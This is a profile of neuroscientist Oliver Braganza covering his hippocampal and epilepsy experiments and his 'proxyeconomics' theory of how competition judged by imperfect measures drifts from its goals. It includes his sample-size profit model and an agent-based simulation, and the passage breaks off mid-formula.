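# Oliver Braganza: from hippocampal physiology to the theory of proxy-based competition

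## Training, posts and present role at the University of Bonn

Oliver Braganza is a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn. He trained as an experimental neurophysiologist, and his laboratory work is on the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, and the inhibitory nerve cells that limit its activity. Since 2018 he has also published on why competition drifts from its purpose when the people who run it judge success by imperfect measures. He calls his theory proxyeconomics.

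In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, Braganza traced his second interest to metascience, the study of how scientists do, fund and judge research. Many researchers feared that extreme competition was harming the quality of their work. Methodologists had known since the 1960s that samples in some disciplines were too small to give accurate results, but this symptom persisted despite decades of warnings. Braganza came to suspect that the cause was institutions selecting scientists by their publications. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

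Many people had illustrated the maxim before Braganza tried to turn it into a theory in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), which includes a computer simulation of competing agents. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), with Braganza as last author, compared cases from economics, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

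### Proxies, goals and the two laws

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, so it sets a standardized test and treats the score as a sign of learning. The score is a fair sign when it has few consequences. Once a teacher's job depends on it, she has a reason to drill the kinds of question that come up, and scores can rise without pupils knowing any more.

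The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the pattern in macroeconomic indicators. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At about the same time, the American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from education and other social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more weight people put on a social indicator in their decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts what it monitors. In the school example, drilling makes the score less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts, but it also takes hours away from teaching, which is the distortion Campbell's law adds. Braganza mostly treats the two laws as names for one phenomenon. He and his co-authors call it proxy failure, in which a proxy becomes a worse guide to its goal because people optimize it.

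Braganza's claim is weaker than Goodhart's law. In the University of Bonn interview, he described a pressure that pushes a measure away from its goal, but said the measure need not become useless, because other mechanisms can limit that pressure. He thinks institutions often have no alternative to using proxies, and he does not want them to stop.

In the 2022 paper, Braganza gives both words narrower, technical meanings. He defines the proxy as a "summary metric of competitiveness", the single scale on which a social system in effect ranks its competitors. For a scientist seeking a post, it would combine the number of her papers, the standing of the journals and anything else that sways a hiring committee. Braganza wants one scale because choosing between options means ranking them. The definition also lets him equate the proxy with fitness in cultural evolution, the process by which some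 practices spread because people copy them or because the people who use them stay in business. He defines the goal as an "arbitrary societal agreement" on what the competition should achieve. In his model the competitors share this goal, just as scientists want to find things out as well as get hired.

A proxy can diverge from its goal for several reasons, some of which involve no bad behaviour. It has to be available when a decision is made, and journal editors must decide whether to accept a study before they can find out whether it replicates. Limited resources also restrict what a proxy can measure, since a test can have only so many questions and a manuscript only so many reviewers. Competitors also learn what counts towards the proxy. On this point, Braganza cites an experiment on neuroscientists, his own profession, in which the journal impact factor, a score based on how often other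 papers cite a journal's articles, triggered a fast and reliable reward signal in their brains.

Braganza argues that nobody can state Goodhart's law without first assuming a goal, so a theory that doesn't specify one can't identify the problem. He concedes that an institution's "goal" can be seen as only what its defenders put forward in public. His argument is right, but he still needs independent evidence that a system has missed its goal. In science, other laboratories can provide it by repeating a study and failing to get the result. Such evidence is much harder to find for markets, whose presumed goal he gives as people's subjective and objective well-being.

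### Studies and early research

According to his curriculum vitae of July 2022, Braganza studied for his diploma, at that time the standard first degree at German universities, in Marburg, Bonn and Montreal between 2004 and 2009. The career note under the 2023 interview lists his subjects as human biology and molecular biomedicine. He went to the Montreal Neurological Institute, a research centre and hospital at McGill University, on a scholarship in 2008.

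In 2009 he began a dissertation in experimental neurophysiology, the study of nerve cells through their electrical activity, at Bonn's Institute of Experimental Epileptology and Cognition Research. He finished in 2015 and stayed on in Heinz Beck's group, where he studied how inhibitory circuits in the hippocampus work and how epilepsy changes them. He is still based at the institute.

By 2018 he was working on both subjects at once. His curriculum vitae lists grants in 2018 and 2019 from BONFOR, the internal research fund of Bonn's medical faculty. In 2018 he also carried out a small project on proxies with 73,500 euros from a Volkswagen Foundation humanities scheme. He dates the award to 2016, while the foundation's record, *Proxy Economics*, gives only the project year. In March 2018 he posted a first preprint of his theory about hospitals, journals and markets, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable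 corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018). He was its sole author and listed only the epileptology institute as his affiliation. By the time the journal version came out in February 2022, he had added a second Bonn affiliation, the Center for Science and Thought, where philosophers and natural scientists work together.

### Posts and affiliations in 2026

Three university pages have information about his present position. They are undated, but all were online between December 2025 and April 2026.

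Braganza's page at the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought, *Dr. Oliver Braganza* (online in April 2026), gives the epileptology institute as his work address. His entry in the university's staff register, *Oliver Braganza* (online in March 2026), places him in the Faculty of Medicine and the same institute and mentions no other centre. The Center for Economics and Neuroscience, where economists and neuroscientists study decisions together, lists him on its page *Principal Investigators* (online in December 2025) as one of five principal investigators, with Holger Gerhardt, Sebastian Kube, Johannes Schultz and Bernd Weber.

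The pages do not contradict one another, but only the institute appears in most of the record. The role in economics and neuroscience looks recent, because it is missing from both the 2022 curriculum vitae and a March 2024 news item, the University of Bonn's *Research Studying Research* (2024), which lists many of his other affiliations. That item adds ImmunoSensation2, a publicly funded research cluster in immunology, and three of Bonn's transdisciplinary research areas, "Life & Health", "Modelling" and "Individuals & Societies". Researchers join these networks alongside their posts.

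Both of Braganza's journal articles from 2023 list a second affiliation alongside Bonn, an institute for socioeconomics, which is at the University of Duisburg-Essen according to the neuroscience article. The Bonn pages from 2025 and 2026 do not mention this affiliation, so he may no longer hold it.

The register also lists Braganza's research topics: experimental neurophysiology, network simulation, and proxy-based optimization in complex systems, with AI and scientific research as the examples. In AI, developers train a system by scoring its output with a formula, and the score is a proxy for what they want.

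The same entry lists a closed project, "AI and Mental Health", about which little is public. It shares its name with two workshops that the research area "Individuals & Societies" held on 8 November and 13 December 2021. According to the workshops' web page, the University of Bonn's *AI & Mental Health*, Tamar Sharon of Radboud University and Saheli Burton of University College London spoke at the first, which covered privacy, fairness and the regulation of technology companies in digital health. The second covered how dealing with AI affects people's minds, and whether the mind itself extends partly into computers. Its speakers were Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School and Elisabeth Hildt of the Illinois Institute of Technology; the poster, the University of Bonn's *AI & Mental Health* (2021), also lists Orsolya Friedrich of the FernUniversität in Hagen. Neither document names Braganza as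 a speaker or contact. Only the register entry links him to the project, and it does not describe his role. The philosopher Uwe Peters, who helped organise the workshops, later joined him in a much larger project.

### The project on scientific practice

That project is "The cultural evolution of scientific practice – from simulation to experimentation", for which Braganza is the primary applicant. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, is paying 1,807,300 euros for it, about twenty-five times as much as his first grant on proxies. The project runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to the foundation's *The cultural evolution of scientific practice*. The part based in Duisburg-Essen started four months later and runs until the end of August 2028.

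His partners are Schultz, from the Center for Economics and Neuroscience; Jakob Kapeller, who directs the Institute for Socioeconomics at Duisburg-Essen; and Peters. In March 2024 the University of Bonn listed Peters as an assistant professor in Utrecht, but the University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Cultural Evolution of Scientific Practice* lists him at Cambridge. The project is the most likely reason for Braganza's place at the Center for Economics and Neuroscience, since Schultz was its acting director when the grant was awarded, though no page confirms this.

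The project builds on simulations, some of them Braganza's, which suggest that careless methods can spread through a field without anyone meaning harm. If many small studies yield more papers than a few large ones, the scientists who run small studies get the posts and teach their habits to their doctoral students. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and people may not behave like its agents. When the project began, its members knew of no experiment that had tested these predictions, so they plan to put human subjects into a laboratory version of scientific competition and observe three decisions: how large a sample to take, whether to use generic terms (wording that extends a finding from the people studied to a whole category), and whom to choose as a collaborator. They also want to measure how much possible reforms would help.

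The University of Duisburg-Essen lists one related output so far, an article about consumers. It does not yet list the experiments on scientists.

### The publication record

Braganza's 2022 curriculum vitae lists eleven publications. Nine are in neuroscience, and he wrote seven of those with Beck. He alone wrote the other two, a model of how scientists choose sample sizes and the 2022 paper on proxyeconomics.

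Braganza warns about proxies such as publication counts, and his total of eleven papers is weak evidence of their quality. Their topics and co-authors are more informative. In mid-2022 his scientific standing rested on laboratory work and circuit simulation, most of it from a single group, with an experienced senior colleague as co-author. He had published two journal papers on proxies but had not yet co-authored one with an economist or a specialist in cultural evolution, although the theory draws on both fields. The main paper came out nearly four years after its preprint, with the words "inevitable corruption" dropped from the title.

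Since then the balance has shifted towards proxies and the economy, with at least three new articles on these subjects and one in neuroscience. The neuroscience article, *Phase information is conserved in sparse, synchronous population-rate-codes* (Müller-Komorowska, Kuru and colleagues, 2023), used computer models to study how a hippocampal circuit passes on information that lies in the timing of nerve impulses. Beck is again a co-author. The comparison of proxy failure across disciplines went online in June 2023, three months before the neuroscience article. Its co-authors include Yohan John from a neural systems laboratory in Boston, Leigh Caldwell of the Irrational Agency in London and Dakota McCoy, who works on materials and biology at Stanford.

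Braganza then wrote an article with Kapeller, who runs an institute for socioeconomics. *Reappraising consumption nudging* (2025) is about the small cues that steer people towards buying more, and what those cues mean for liberty during a climate crisis. Later that year, Braganza published a paper of his own in the *Review of Evolutionary Political Economy* on the aggregate consequences of such nudges.

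## Experiments and simulations on the hippocampus and epilepsy

The hippocampus lies in the brain's temporal lobe. Signals from the cortex pass through its dentate gyrus, then CA3, then CA1. Braganza's dissertation and his main experimental paper are about the dentate gyrus, whose principal nerve cells are granule cells. He has also worked on CA1 and on the hippocampus's non-neuronal cells, in both cases to study epilepsy.

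### Pattern separation and feedback inhibition

Many neuroscientists think that the dentate gyrus helps to keep similar memories apart. The *eLife* digest of *Quantitative properties of a feedback circuit predict frequency-dependent pattern separation* (2020) gives the example of someone who parks the same car in the same car park at the same hour every day, and has to pick out today's space from many similar memories. In pattern separation, the dentate gyrus turns two similar inputs into patterns of activity that overlap less than the inputs did, which would make this easier.

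In his dissertation, *Steep, Spatially Graded Recruitment of Feedback Inhibition* (2016), Braganza traced the idea to David Marr, who proposed in 1971 that CA3 could store memories because its cells excite one another so extensively. Later theorists found that overlapping patterns interfere badly in such networks, which can store far more if their inputs are distinct. The dentate gyrus, just upstream of CA3, looks well suited to supplying distinct inputs because it has about ten times as many principal cells as the region that sends it input, and very few of them fire at any moment.

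Feedback inhibition may keep that number low. Active granule cells excite inhibitory cells called interneurons, which then dampen the granule cells. The more granule cells fire, the stronger this inhibition becomes, and in theory only the cells with the strongest input keep firing. In feedforward inhibition, the incoming fibres excite the interneurons directly, so the inhibition depends on how strong the input is, not on how many granule cells have responded.

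### Measurements in mouse brain slices

Whether feedback inhibition can do this job depends on how many granule cells must be active to trigger it. Nobody could work that out from the circuit's parts, since the dentate gyrus has at least five types of interneuron and some of them inhibit one another. Braganza, Mueller-Komorowska, Tony Kelly and Heinz Beck (2020) therefore treated the circuit as a black box, measuring what share of granule cells was active and how much inhibition a granule cell received in return.

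The team cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from mouse brains and placed an electrode on the granule cells' outgoing fibres. A pulse there travels backwards to the cell bodies and makes some granule cells fire. They recorded the inhibitory current in one granule cell and used a dye that brightens with calcium to see which of its neighbours had fired. The electrode could also have excited interneurons directly, which would have spoiled the measurement. To check for this, they blocked the chemical signal by which granule cells excite interneurons, and kept only the eight of 21 experiments in which the inhibition then disappeared.

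Inhibition rose steeply with the share of active granule cells. It reached about 90% of its maximum when fewer than 3% of the cells were active, and levelled off when 3.7% (± 1.7 percentage points) were active. Only six slices yielded both measurements, so the curve combines averages from partly different slices.

A second method gave nearly the same result, and this agreement is the best reason to trust the 4% figure, because the two methods have different weaknesses. The researchers bred mice whose granule cells respond to light and aimed a laser spot eight micrometres wide at the slice. Inhibition again levelled off when about 4% of granule cells were active. When they lit the whole slice, every granule cell they tested fired, yet maximum inhibition was only slightly higher (357 picoamperes, against 344 with the spot). Braganza had already reported the 4% figure in his dissertation.

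A single granule cell did not seem to trigger inhibition, although one cell can be enough in CA3 and the neocortex. The team made one granule cell fire bursts of ten impulses while recording from another nearby, and found no inhibition in 15 tests on 11 pairs of cells. However, 15 tests are too few to rule out rare cases. A larger study that they cite found such connections in 0.124% of cases, and at that rate 15 tests would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of finding one.

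Inhibition was strongest near the active cells and weakened with distance. It also grew with repetition, which the authors believe nobody had described before in this region. They gave ten pulses in a row and compared the last three responses with the first. At one pulse per second the responses did not change, but at 10, 30 and 50 per second the later responses were 1.4, 1.8 and 2.1 times as large. In CA1 the same kind of inhibition weakens with repetition. The growth probably comes from the granule cells' connections to the interneurons, which also strengthened during a train of pulses.

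### The circuit simulation

Braganza and his co-authors then adapted an existing computer model of the dentate gyrus, with 2,000 granule cells, 400 input fibres and about a hundred other cells. They adjusted it until it reproduced their measurements. They made no further changes before testing pattern separation, so they could not tune the model towards the result they wanted.

Each input pattern activated 24 neighbouring fibres for 0.6 seconds, and each new pattern shifted the group by one fibre. Two patterns that were *k* steps apart therefore shared 24 − *k* fibres, from complete overlap down to none. The input came in waves at either 10 Hz (a theta rhythm) or 30 Hz (a slow gamma rhythm). Theta is prominent when animals explore, and gamma when they meet something new. The average strength of the input was the same for both rhythms.

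For every pair of patterns, the team calculated the correlation between the firing rates of the input fibres, R_in, and the correlation between the resulting firing rates of the granule cells, R_out. Pattern separation is the difference:

separation = R_in − R_out

To find out how much of the pattern separation came from feedback inhibition, they removed the granule cells' connections to the interneurons, ran the same inputs again and measured how much R_out rose.

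Feedback inhibition improved separation at both rhythms, but more at gamma, and the gain was largest for inputs that were already very similar. For pairs with an R_in between 0.9 and 1, it lowered the output correlation by 0.04 at theta and 0.09 at gamma. Both are modest changes in a correlation close to 1. The reported standardized effect is very large (Cohen's d of 4.1), but it comes from seven random versions of one model, so it reflects how consistent the simulation is and doesn't measure how much animals vary.

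Part of the explanation is that fewer granule cells fired at gamma, and small groups of active cells overlap less. Timing probably matters too. In the simulation, feedback inhibition took most of a 100-millisecond theta wave to become effective, and by then the input was already fading. Gamma waves arrive every 33 milliseconds, so inhibition triggered by one wave can still be present when the next arrives. This account is plausible but incomplete, because the advantage of gamma survived in simulations where inhibition faded twice as fast or five times as slowly.

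Low activity cannot fully explain the better separation at gamma either. When the team adjusted the theta input until as few granule cells fired as at gamma, separation of very similar inputs was still worse. They conclude that groups of granule cells compete directly. Two nearly identical inputs differ in only a few fibres and drive mostly the same cells. If the cells with a slight lead fire first and trigger inhibition that silences the others, those few fibres can determine which cells end up active.

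The result held for two other measures of similarity, for rhythms up to 100 Hz, and for a model with twice the feedforward drive. The growth of inhibition with repetition accounted for about a fifth of the feedback effect. The concentration of inhibition near the active cells did not improve average separation.

### From circuits to behaviour

The study did not test memory in mice. A slice loses most of the connections that run along the length of the hippocampus, and a computer generated the rhythms. The team compared their 4% with recordings from living animals, from which they estimate that fewer than 2% of granule cells are active within a tenth of a second. At that level, feedback inhibition would operate in the range where it responds most steeply. But the estimate assumes that the cells fire at random, whereas the team's argument depends on rhythms.

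The sample sizes also limit the conclusions. Braganza and colleagues write that they chose them by the norms of their field, so their tests could detect only large effects, such as a difference of more than one standard deviation in paired tests. This hardly affects the finding that inhibition rises steeply, because the rise was obvious, but it weakens the findings of no difference. For example, they report that distant inhibition was equally strong in the two halves of the dentate gyrus, although the difference only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

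The model makes a testable prediction. *Inhibitory Circuits of the CA3-Dentate Gyrus System*, the dissertation of Braganza's co-author Müller-Komorowska, states in behavioural terms that disturbing the rhythms could affect pattern separation in the hippocampus.

Other modellers leave out feedback inhibition. *Selective inhibition in CA3*, a simulation study from 2025, uses a dentate gyrus in which signals only run forwards, and treats this as sufficient for pattern separation. Successful separation in a simulation is therefore weak evidence for any particular circuit. The 2025 study does not refute the 2020 result, because Braganza's team had said that their model could not settle how much each kind of inhibition contributes. Measuring the contribution of feedback inhibition would require switching it off in an animal while leaving feedforward inhibition intact, which is difficult because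 some interneurons take part in both.

In *The Circuit Motif as a Conceptual Tool for Multilevel Neuroscience* (2018), Braganza and Beck had already discussed how to get from cells to behaviour. Neuroscientists can now switch chosen cells on or off in a moving animal while recording from many others. Braganza and Beck warn that such experiments can mislead if nobody knows exactly what the manipulation does and there is no clear hypothesis, because some of the many things measured will appear to change by chance. They want hypotheses that researchers can test at several levels, and suggest building them around circuit motifs, which are small wiring patterns, such as feedback inhibition, that recur across the brain.

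Fruit flies provide the clearest case, which Braganza describes in his dissertation. Theorists had long predicted that a circuit that measures total activity and reduces it would help distinguish similar inputs. In the fly's smell system, a single interneuron inhibits the whole population of neurons in this way, and flies became worse at distinguishing odours when researchers inactivated it. One hypothesis thus covered the wiring, the computation and the behaviour. Mammals are harder to study this way because many kinds of interneuron contribute to the inhibition. Braganza concedes that any real function involves several motifs and that one interneuron can belong to more than one, but he thinks matching single motifs with single functions has still been useful. The 2020 study uses this approach to examine the computation but not behaviour.

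He also contributed to two papers from Beck's group on acetylcholine, a signalling chemical that reaches the hippocampus from a region called the septum. He was third author, after Holger Dannenberg and Milan Pabst, of a 2015 paper on how direct and indirect pathways from the septum together coordinate firing in the hippocampus. He was second author, after Pabst, of a 2016 paper that found that acetylcholine can inhibit granule cells indirectly, by activating astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell, which then excite the interneurons.

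### Albumin and the coupling of astrocytes

He also studied astrocytes in his earlier work on epilepsy. These are glial cells, which support neurons, and they form networks through channels called gap junctions. Neurons release potassium when they fire, and if it builds up, it makes neighbouring neurons more excitable. Networked astrocytes can help carry the potassium away.

The blood–brain barrier normally keeps albumin, a common blood protein, out of the brain, but albumin can leak in after an injury or a stroke. Researchers suspected that it helps cause epilepsy. In *Albumin is taken up by hippocampal NG2 cells and astrocytes* (2012), Braganza, Bedner, Hüttmann and colleagues injected fluorescent albumin into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of living mice. They later filled single astrocytes with a tracer to see how well it passed to neighbouring cells. Christian Steinhäuser was the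 last author, and Beck was not involved.

Astrocytes, neurons and NG2 cells, another type of glial cell, all took up albumin, and NG2 cells took up the most. Coupling between astrocytes had fallen significantly after one day but returned to normal within five days. Neither the electrical properties of the glial cells nor the activity of the gene for the main gap junction protein changed, so something other than reduced gene activity must have caused the fall. The authors expected such changes to upset the balance of potassium and contribute to epilepsy. The link to epilepsy was an inference, and a fall in coupling that lasts only a few days may not explain a chronic disease.

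Later research supports the importance of coupling more than the role of albumin. According to the review *Astrocytes as Initiators of Epilepsy* (2022), astrocytes in scarred hippocampus from human patients had lost their coupling completely, although only one study had measured it. These cells, too, had no shortage of the gap junction protein, but its location and chemical state had changed. In *Initiation of Experimental Temporal Lobe Epilepsy by Early Astrocyte Uncoupling* (2021), researchers induced epilepsy in animals and after four hours found plenty of leaked albumin, but none inside astrocytes. Coupling fell even when they blocked the signalling pathway through which albumin was thought to act. Albumin can reduce coupling, as the 2012 experiment showed, but it probably does not start the process after a seizure.

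### Feedback inhibition in chronic epilepsy

A mechanism that limits activity in the hippocampus should also matter for seizures. Pothmann, Klos and colleagues tested this in *Altered Dynamics of Canonical Feedback Inhibition Predicts Increased Burst Transmission in Chronic Epilepsy* (2019). Braganza was the third of seven authors, who also included Raoul-Martin Memmesheimer, a specialist in network models, and Beck, the last author. They studied CA1, the last of the three stages, whose principal cells are pyramidal cells.

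The team compared healthy rats with rats that had chronic epilepsy after treatment with the drug pilocarpine. In the epileptic rats, two types of interneuron were much harder to excite. When many pyramidal cells fired together, the first, rapid wave of feedback inhibition was largely missing. Klos, Pothmann and colleagues (2018) reported in *Modeling the altered function of canonical feedback inhibitory circuits in chronic epilepsy*, a conference abstract on the same project, that the pyramidal cells had also become less excitable. Less excitable cells need less inhibition, so the consequences of the lost feedback were not obvious.

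They therefore simulated the healthy and the epileptic circuit. Bursts of activity from CA3 passed through the epileptic circuit more strongly, which could help a seizure spread. To look for causes, they altered a simulated interneuron until it behaved like those in the sick rats. According to the University of Bonn's press release, which the Bernstein Network published as *Epilepsy: Function of 'brake cells' disrupted* (2019), the results suggested that the interneurons released too little of their signalling chemical and had leaky membranes that could not hold a voltage well.

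A good fit shows that these faults could produce the behaviour, but other faults might produce it too. Beck said in the release that the group still had to find out whether these two faults were responsible. He called the work pure basic research and said it was "by no means clear" that patients would benefit, and that any benefit would take many more years.

Evidence from other groups makes it harder to describe epilepsy as a simple loss of inhibition. *Perisomatic Inhibition and Its Relation to Epilepsy and to Synchrony Generation* (2021) calls this a tempting theory that many studies have contradicted. A 2025 review, *Seizures beget more seizures*, describes a model of temporal lobe epilepsy in which pyramidal cells received less inhibition on their branches but more on the cell body, where the interneurons were overactive. Pothmann's team found the opposite in basket cells, which inhibit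 the cell body, but their claim concerns only the first moments after many cells fire together. An interneuron can respond too weakly in those moments even if total inhibition over a longer period is normal or high.

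## Mathematical models of small samples and of competition

Braganza's worry about academic competition first led him to a broad theory. The Volkswagen Foundation gave him his first grant for this work, on "a transdisciplinary theory of competition with imperfect information", through its "Originalitätsverdacht?" scheme (roughly, "Suspected of originality?"). In 2018 he also won an award at a complex-systems conference.

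The preprint was first titled *Proxyeconomics, An agent based model of Campbell's law in competitive societal systems* (2018). The words "inevitable corruption" were added to the title in 2019 and replaced by "a theory and model" in the 2022 journal article. The last title suits the results best, because the simulation's main finding is that the drift towards the proxy can be stopped partway.

Before the simulation appeared in a journal, he published a simpler model of an experimenter's decision about how many people, animals or cells to study.

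### Why small samples can pay

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that is really there. Scientists usually aim for 80%, but estimates for various fields of neuroscience average between 8% and 31%, largely because samples are small. Braganza (2020), in *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, asked which sample size would earn a scientist the most money. He assumed that scientists can publish only statistically significant positive findings, and that only publications bring in grants. The profit from a study is then:

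profit = IF × [0.05(1 − b) + power × b] − s

- *s* is the sample size in each of the two groups that the study compares. A pair, one from each group, costs one unit, so *s* is also the cost of the study.
- *b* is the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true.
- *IF* is the income factor, the average grant income from one publication, counted in the number of pairs it would buy. It has nothing to do with the journal impact factor.
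- *power* depends on *s* and on the effect size *d*, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.
- 0.05 is the probability that a test of a false hypothesis comes out significant anyway.

The square bracket is therefore the chance of a publishable result, whether false or true. For a medium effect (d = 0.5) and an income factor of 200, a tiny study and a conventional one compare as follows:

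| Sample size per group (s) | Power | Profit at b = 0.2 | Profit at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 0.09 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 64 | about 0.80 | −24 | 21 |

The first profit, for example, is 200 × (0.04 + 0.018) − 4 = 7.6.

When only one hypothesis in five is true, the tiny study makes a profit and the large one loses money. Extra power raises income only when the hypothesis is true, which happens too rarely to cover the cost of 60 more pairs. Most of the tiny study's income comes from false positives, which account for 0.040 of its 0.058 chance of a publishable result. About 69% of its publishable findings would therefore be wrong, compared with 20% for the large study.

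When half the hypotheses are true, the large study earns about twice as much as the tiny one. Even then, the most profitable size is in the forties rather than 64, because a pair added near 64 costs one unit and brings in only about 0.6.

Braganza suggests that competition could spread profitable habits even among scientists who never make this calculation, so the result does not depend on their making it. His own laboratory paper on the dentate gyrus, published the same year, used sample sizes that followed the norms of his field.

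### Predictions and evidence

In the example, the most profitable sample size stays at the minimum of four until the base rate *b* is between 0.3 and 0.4, and then climbs steeply. Only base rates from about 0.4 to 0.6 lead to moderate power.

Braganza then drew 1,000 random combinations of *b*, *d* and *IF* from each of several plausible sets of distributions, with effect sizes matched to published research. The distribution of statistical power always had two peaks, one very low and one high. In the sets he considers more realistic, where most hypotheses are false, 26% to 40% of positive findings were true. That share is an upper limit on how many would replicate.

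Several reviews have found two peaks in the statistical power of real studies, which supports his model. Replication rates fit less well, because he predicted rates below 50% and two of the five he cites are higher. He cites 11% and 22% from the pharmaceutical industry, and 36%, 61% and 62% from academic studies in psychology and experimental economics. He suggests that fields differ in their base rates, which is plausible, but until someone measures *b*, this explanation could fit almost any replication rate.

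His model also predicts smaller samples where true effects are rare. This seems to fit prestigious journals, which favour surprising findings and tend to publish studies with smaller samples. The model further predicts that larger effects go with larger samples, but published studies show the opposite. Braganza suspects this is due to the winner's curse, in which a small study reaches significance only if it happens to overestimate the effect, so small samples end up paired with large reported effects. The works he cites for this include a 2015 study he co-authored on viral traces in epilepsy patients' brain tissue.

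He proposes comparing the original sample sizes with effect sizes from meta-analyses, which are less affected by this distortion because they pool many studies. This would test the model well, because scientists who planned for adequate power would do the opposite and take larger samples for smaller effects. For the predicted link between income and sample size, he had only the indirect evidence that studies use larger samples when sampling is cheaper, which almost any theory would predict.

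None of this evidence comes from experiments, which is the gap that his current project is meant to fill.

### Paying for conclusive negative results

Braganza also used the model to try out conditional equivalence testing, a remedy the statisticians Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson proposed in 2018. If a study finds no significant effect, the scientist runs a second test of whether the data rule out any effect above a limit she set in advance. If they do, she can publish a conclusive negative result. Scientists can then earn income from false hypotheses too, and large samples can be profitable even where true effects are rare. With an income factor of 100, an effect size of 1 and a base rate of 0.2 or less, power at the most profitable sample size rose from about 20% to nearly 100%.

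For d = 0.5 and IF = 200, the remedy left the most profitable sample size unchanged when the limit was half the expected effect. It worked much better when the limit was the full expected effect. That limit is generous, because a scientist could then publish a negative result about an effect that exists but is smaller than expected. Braganza concedes that the remedy needs funders who reward negative findings with money. He is more doubtful about the popular proposal to tighten the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, because in his model, research where true effects are rare would then often run at a loss.

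The model's results depend on the assumption that only positive findings earn income. Paying the same for every study, whatever it found, would not encourage larger samples, because profit would be IF − s and the smallest study would always be the most profitable. Larger samples become attractive when funders pay for conclusive results, whether positive or negative.

The model also assumes that scientists maximize their profit per study. A scientist with a fixed stock of 64 pairs could run sixteen studies of four pairs each. Even at a base rate of 0.5, she could expect about 1.1 publishable results (16 × 0.07), compared with 0.4 from a single study of all 64 pairs. The high peak in the distribution of power therefore depends on scientists running short of hypotheses, or of time to write papers, before they run short of samples.

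### The natural selection of bad science

Braganza's second model builds on *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), in which Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated competing research groups. They treated scientific methods as subject to cultural evolution, a view that *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) sets out more generally. In the 2016 simulation, less rigorous groups produce more papers, and groups with more papers pass their methods on to more successors. Careless methods take over under most plausible conditions, even though nobody in the simulation changes methods in response to incentives.

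*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) raises doubts about one part of this story. Leibel studied the publication records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields of science, engineering and health between 1996 and 2024. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but they also worked in much larger teams. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, Leibel found that output per person had stayed level or fallen in every field. He argues that researchers can lengthen their publication lists by collaborating, without cutting corners.

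This makes rising paper counts weaker evidence that science is getting worse. It is a smaller problem for Braganza's sample-size model, which explains why small samples persist and does not depend on rising output. Leibel did not measure rigour. His main analysis also covers only people who published for at least ten years, so it cannot show whether the researchers who left were more careful than those who stayed.

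Braganza objected that the simulated scientists in the 2016 model cannot perceive the goal of good research, so they cannot care about it. He gave his own agents an intrinsic wish to serve that goal and let them decide how hard to work. For this he drew on economists' models of employees who divide their effort between tasks that an employer can and cannot measure.

### How the simulation works

Each agent has a level of effort, *e*, and a practice, which Braganza describes as an angle, θ. At θ = 0° the practice serves only the proxy. A second angle, γ, lies between the proxy and the goal, and a smaller γ means a better proxy. An agent produces:

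proxy value = e · cos θ

goal value = e · cos(γ − θ)

In most runs γ is 45°, an imperfect but informative proxy. Ten units of effort then yield:

| Practice angle (θ) | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (all for the proxy) | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 45° (all for the goal) | 7.1 | 10.0 |

The agent at 45° needs 41% more effort to match the proxy score of the agent at 0°, which doubles its effort cost because that cost rises with the square of effort. The table also shows that this setting limits the damage, since even an agent that serves only the proxy loses just 29% of the goal value at a given effort. In the 2018 version the goal value was e · sin θ, equivalent to γ = 90°, so an agent that served only the proxy contributed nothing to the goal.

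A typical run has 100 agents, and Braganza ran each level of competition ten times. Every round has two phases. In the decision phase the agents take turns, in random order, to compare eleven possible changes in effort and pick the best. Each one weighs three things:

- its intrinsic reward, which is its goal value multiplied by a constant, *g*
- its standing in the competition, measured from the proxy score that separates winners from losers
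- the cost of effort, e²/t, where *t* is its talent

Braganza took the formula for standing from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. Falling short of the threshold by a given amount lowers standing 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount raises standing, and each further step away from the threshold has a slightly smaller effect.

In the selection phase, each loser usually has a 10% chance of leaving the profession. If 60% of agents are losers, about six leave per round. A randomly chosen winner fills each vacancy with a successor that inherits the winner's practice angle, give or take a couple of degrees. Successors do not inherit talent, so selection can keep talented agents in the profession but cannot breed more of them.

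### The best level of competition

When agents had no intrinsic motivation (g = 0), both proxy and goal values after 100 rounds were highest when about 60% of agents were losers. Agents had little reason to work hard under weak competition, and many fell so far behind under very strong competition that they gave up. Those with goal-oriented practices gave up first, even the talented ones, and some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners.

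This optimum comes mainly from discouragement. It moved only to about 70% losers when Braganza switched selection off, but vanished when he replaced the curve from prospect theory with a straight line. The general pattern is credible, since experiments on contests find that people who are far behind reduce their effort. But the 60% figure depends on the model's settings, so it is no guide for a real funding agency.

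When the proxy is worse, judging the system by it can also lead people to make the system too competitive. At γ = 90°, the proxy value still peaked at about 60% losers, while the goal did best under much weaker competition.

### What stops the drift

Braganza then set the intrinsic motivation to a moderate level (g = 1) and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. Practices drifted towards the proxy but stopped short of it. Stronger competition sped up the drift but didn't change where it stopped. The best level of competition fell to about 20% losers.

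The drift stops because agents that serve only the proxy lose one of their reasons to work. A simplified calculation makes this visible. Suppose that each unit of proxy value is worth a constant amount, *k*, to an agent. Its best effort is then:

e = (t/2) · [g · cos(γ − θ) + k · cos θ]

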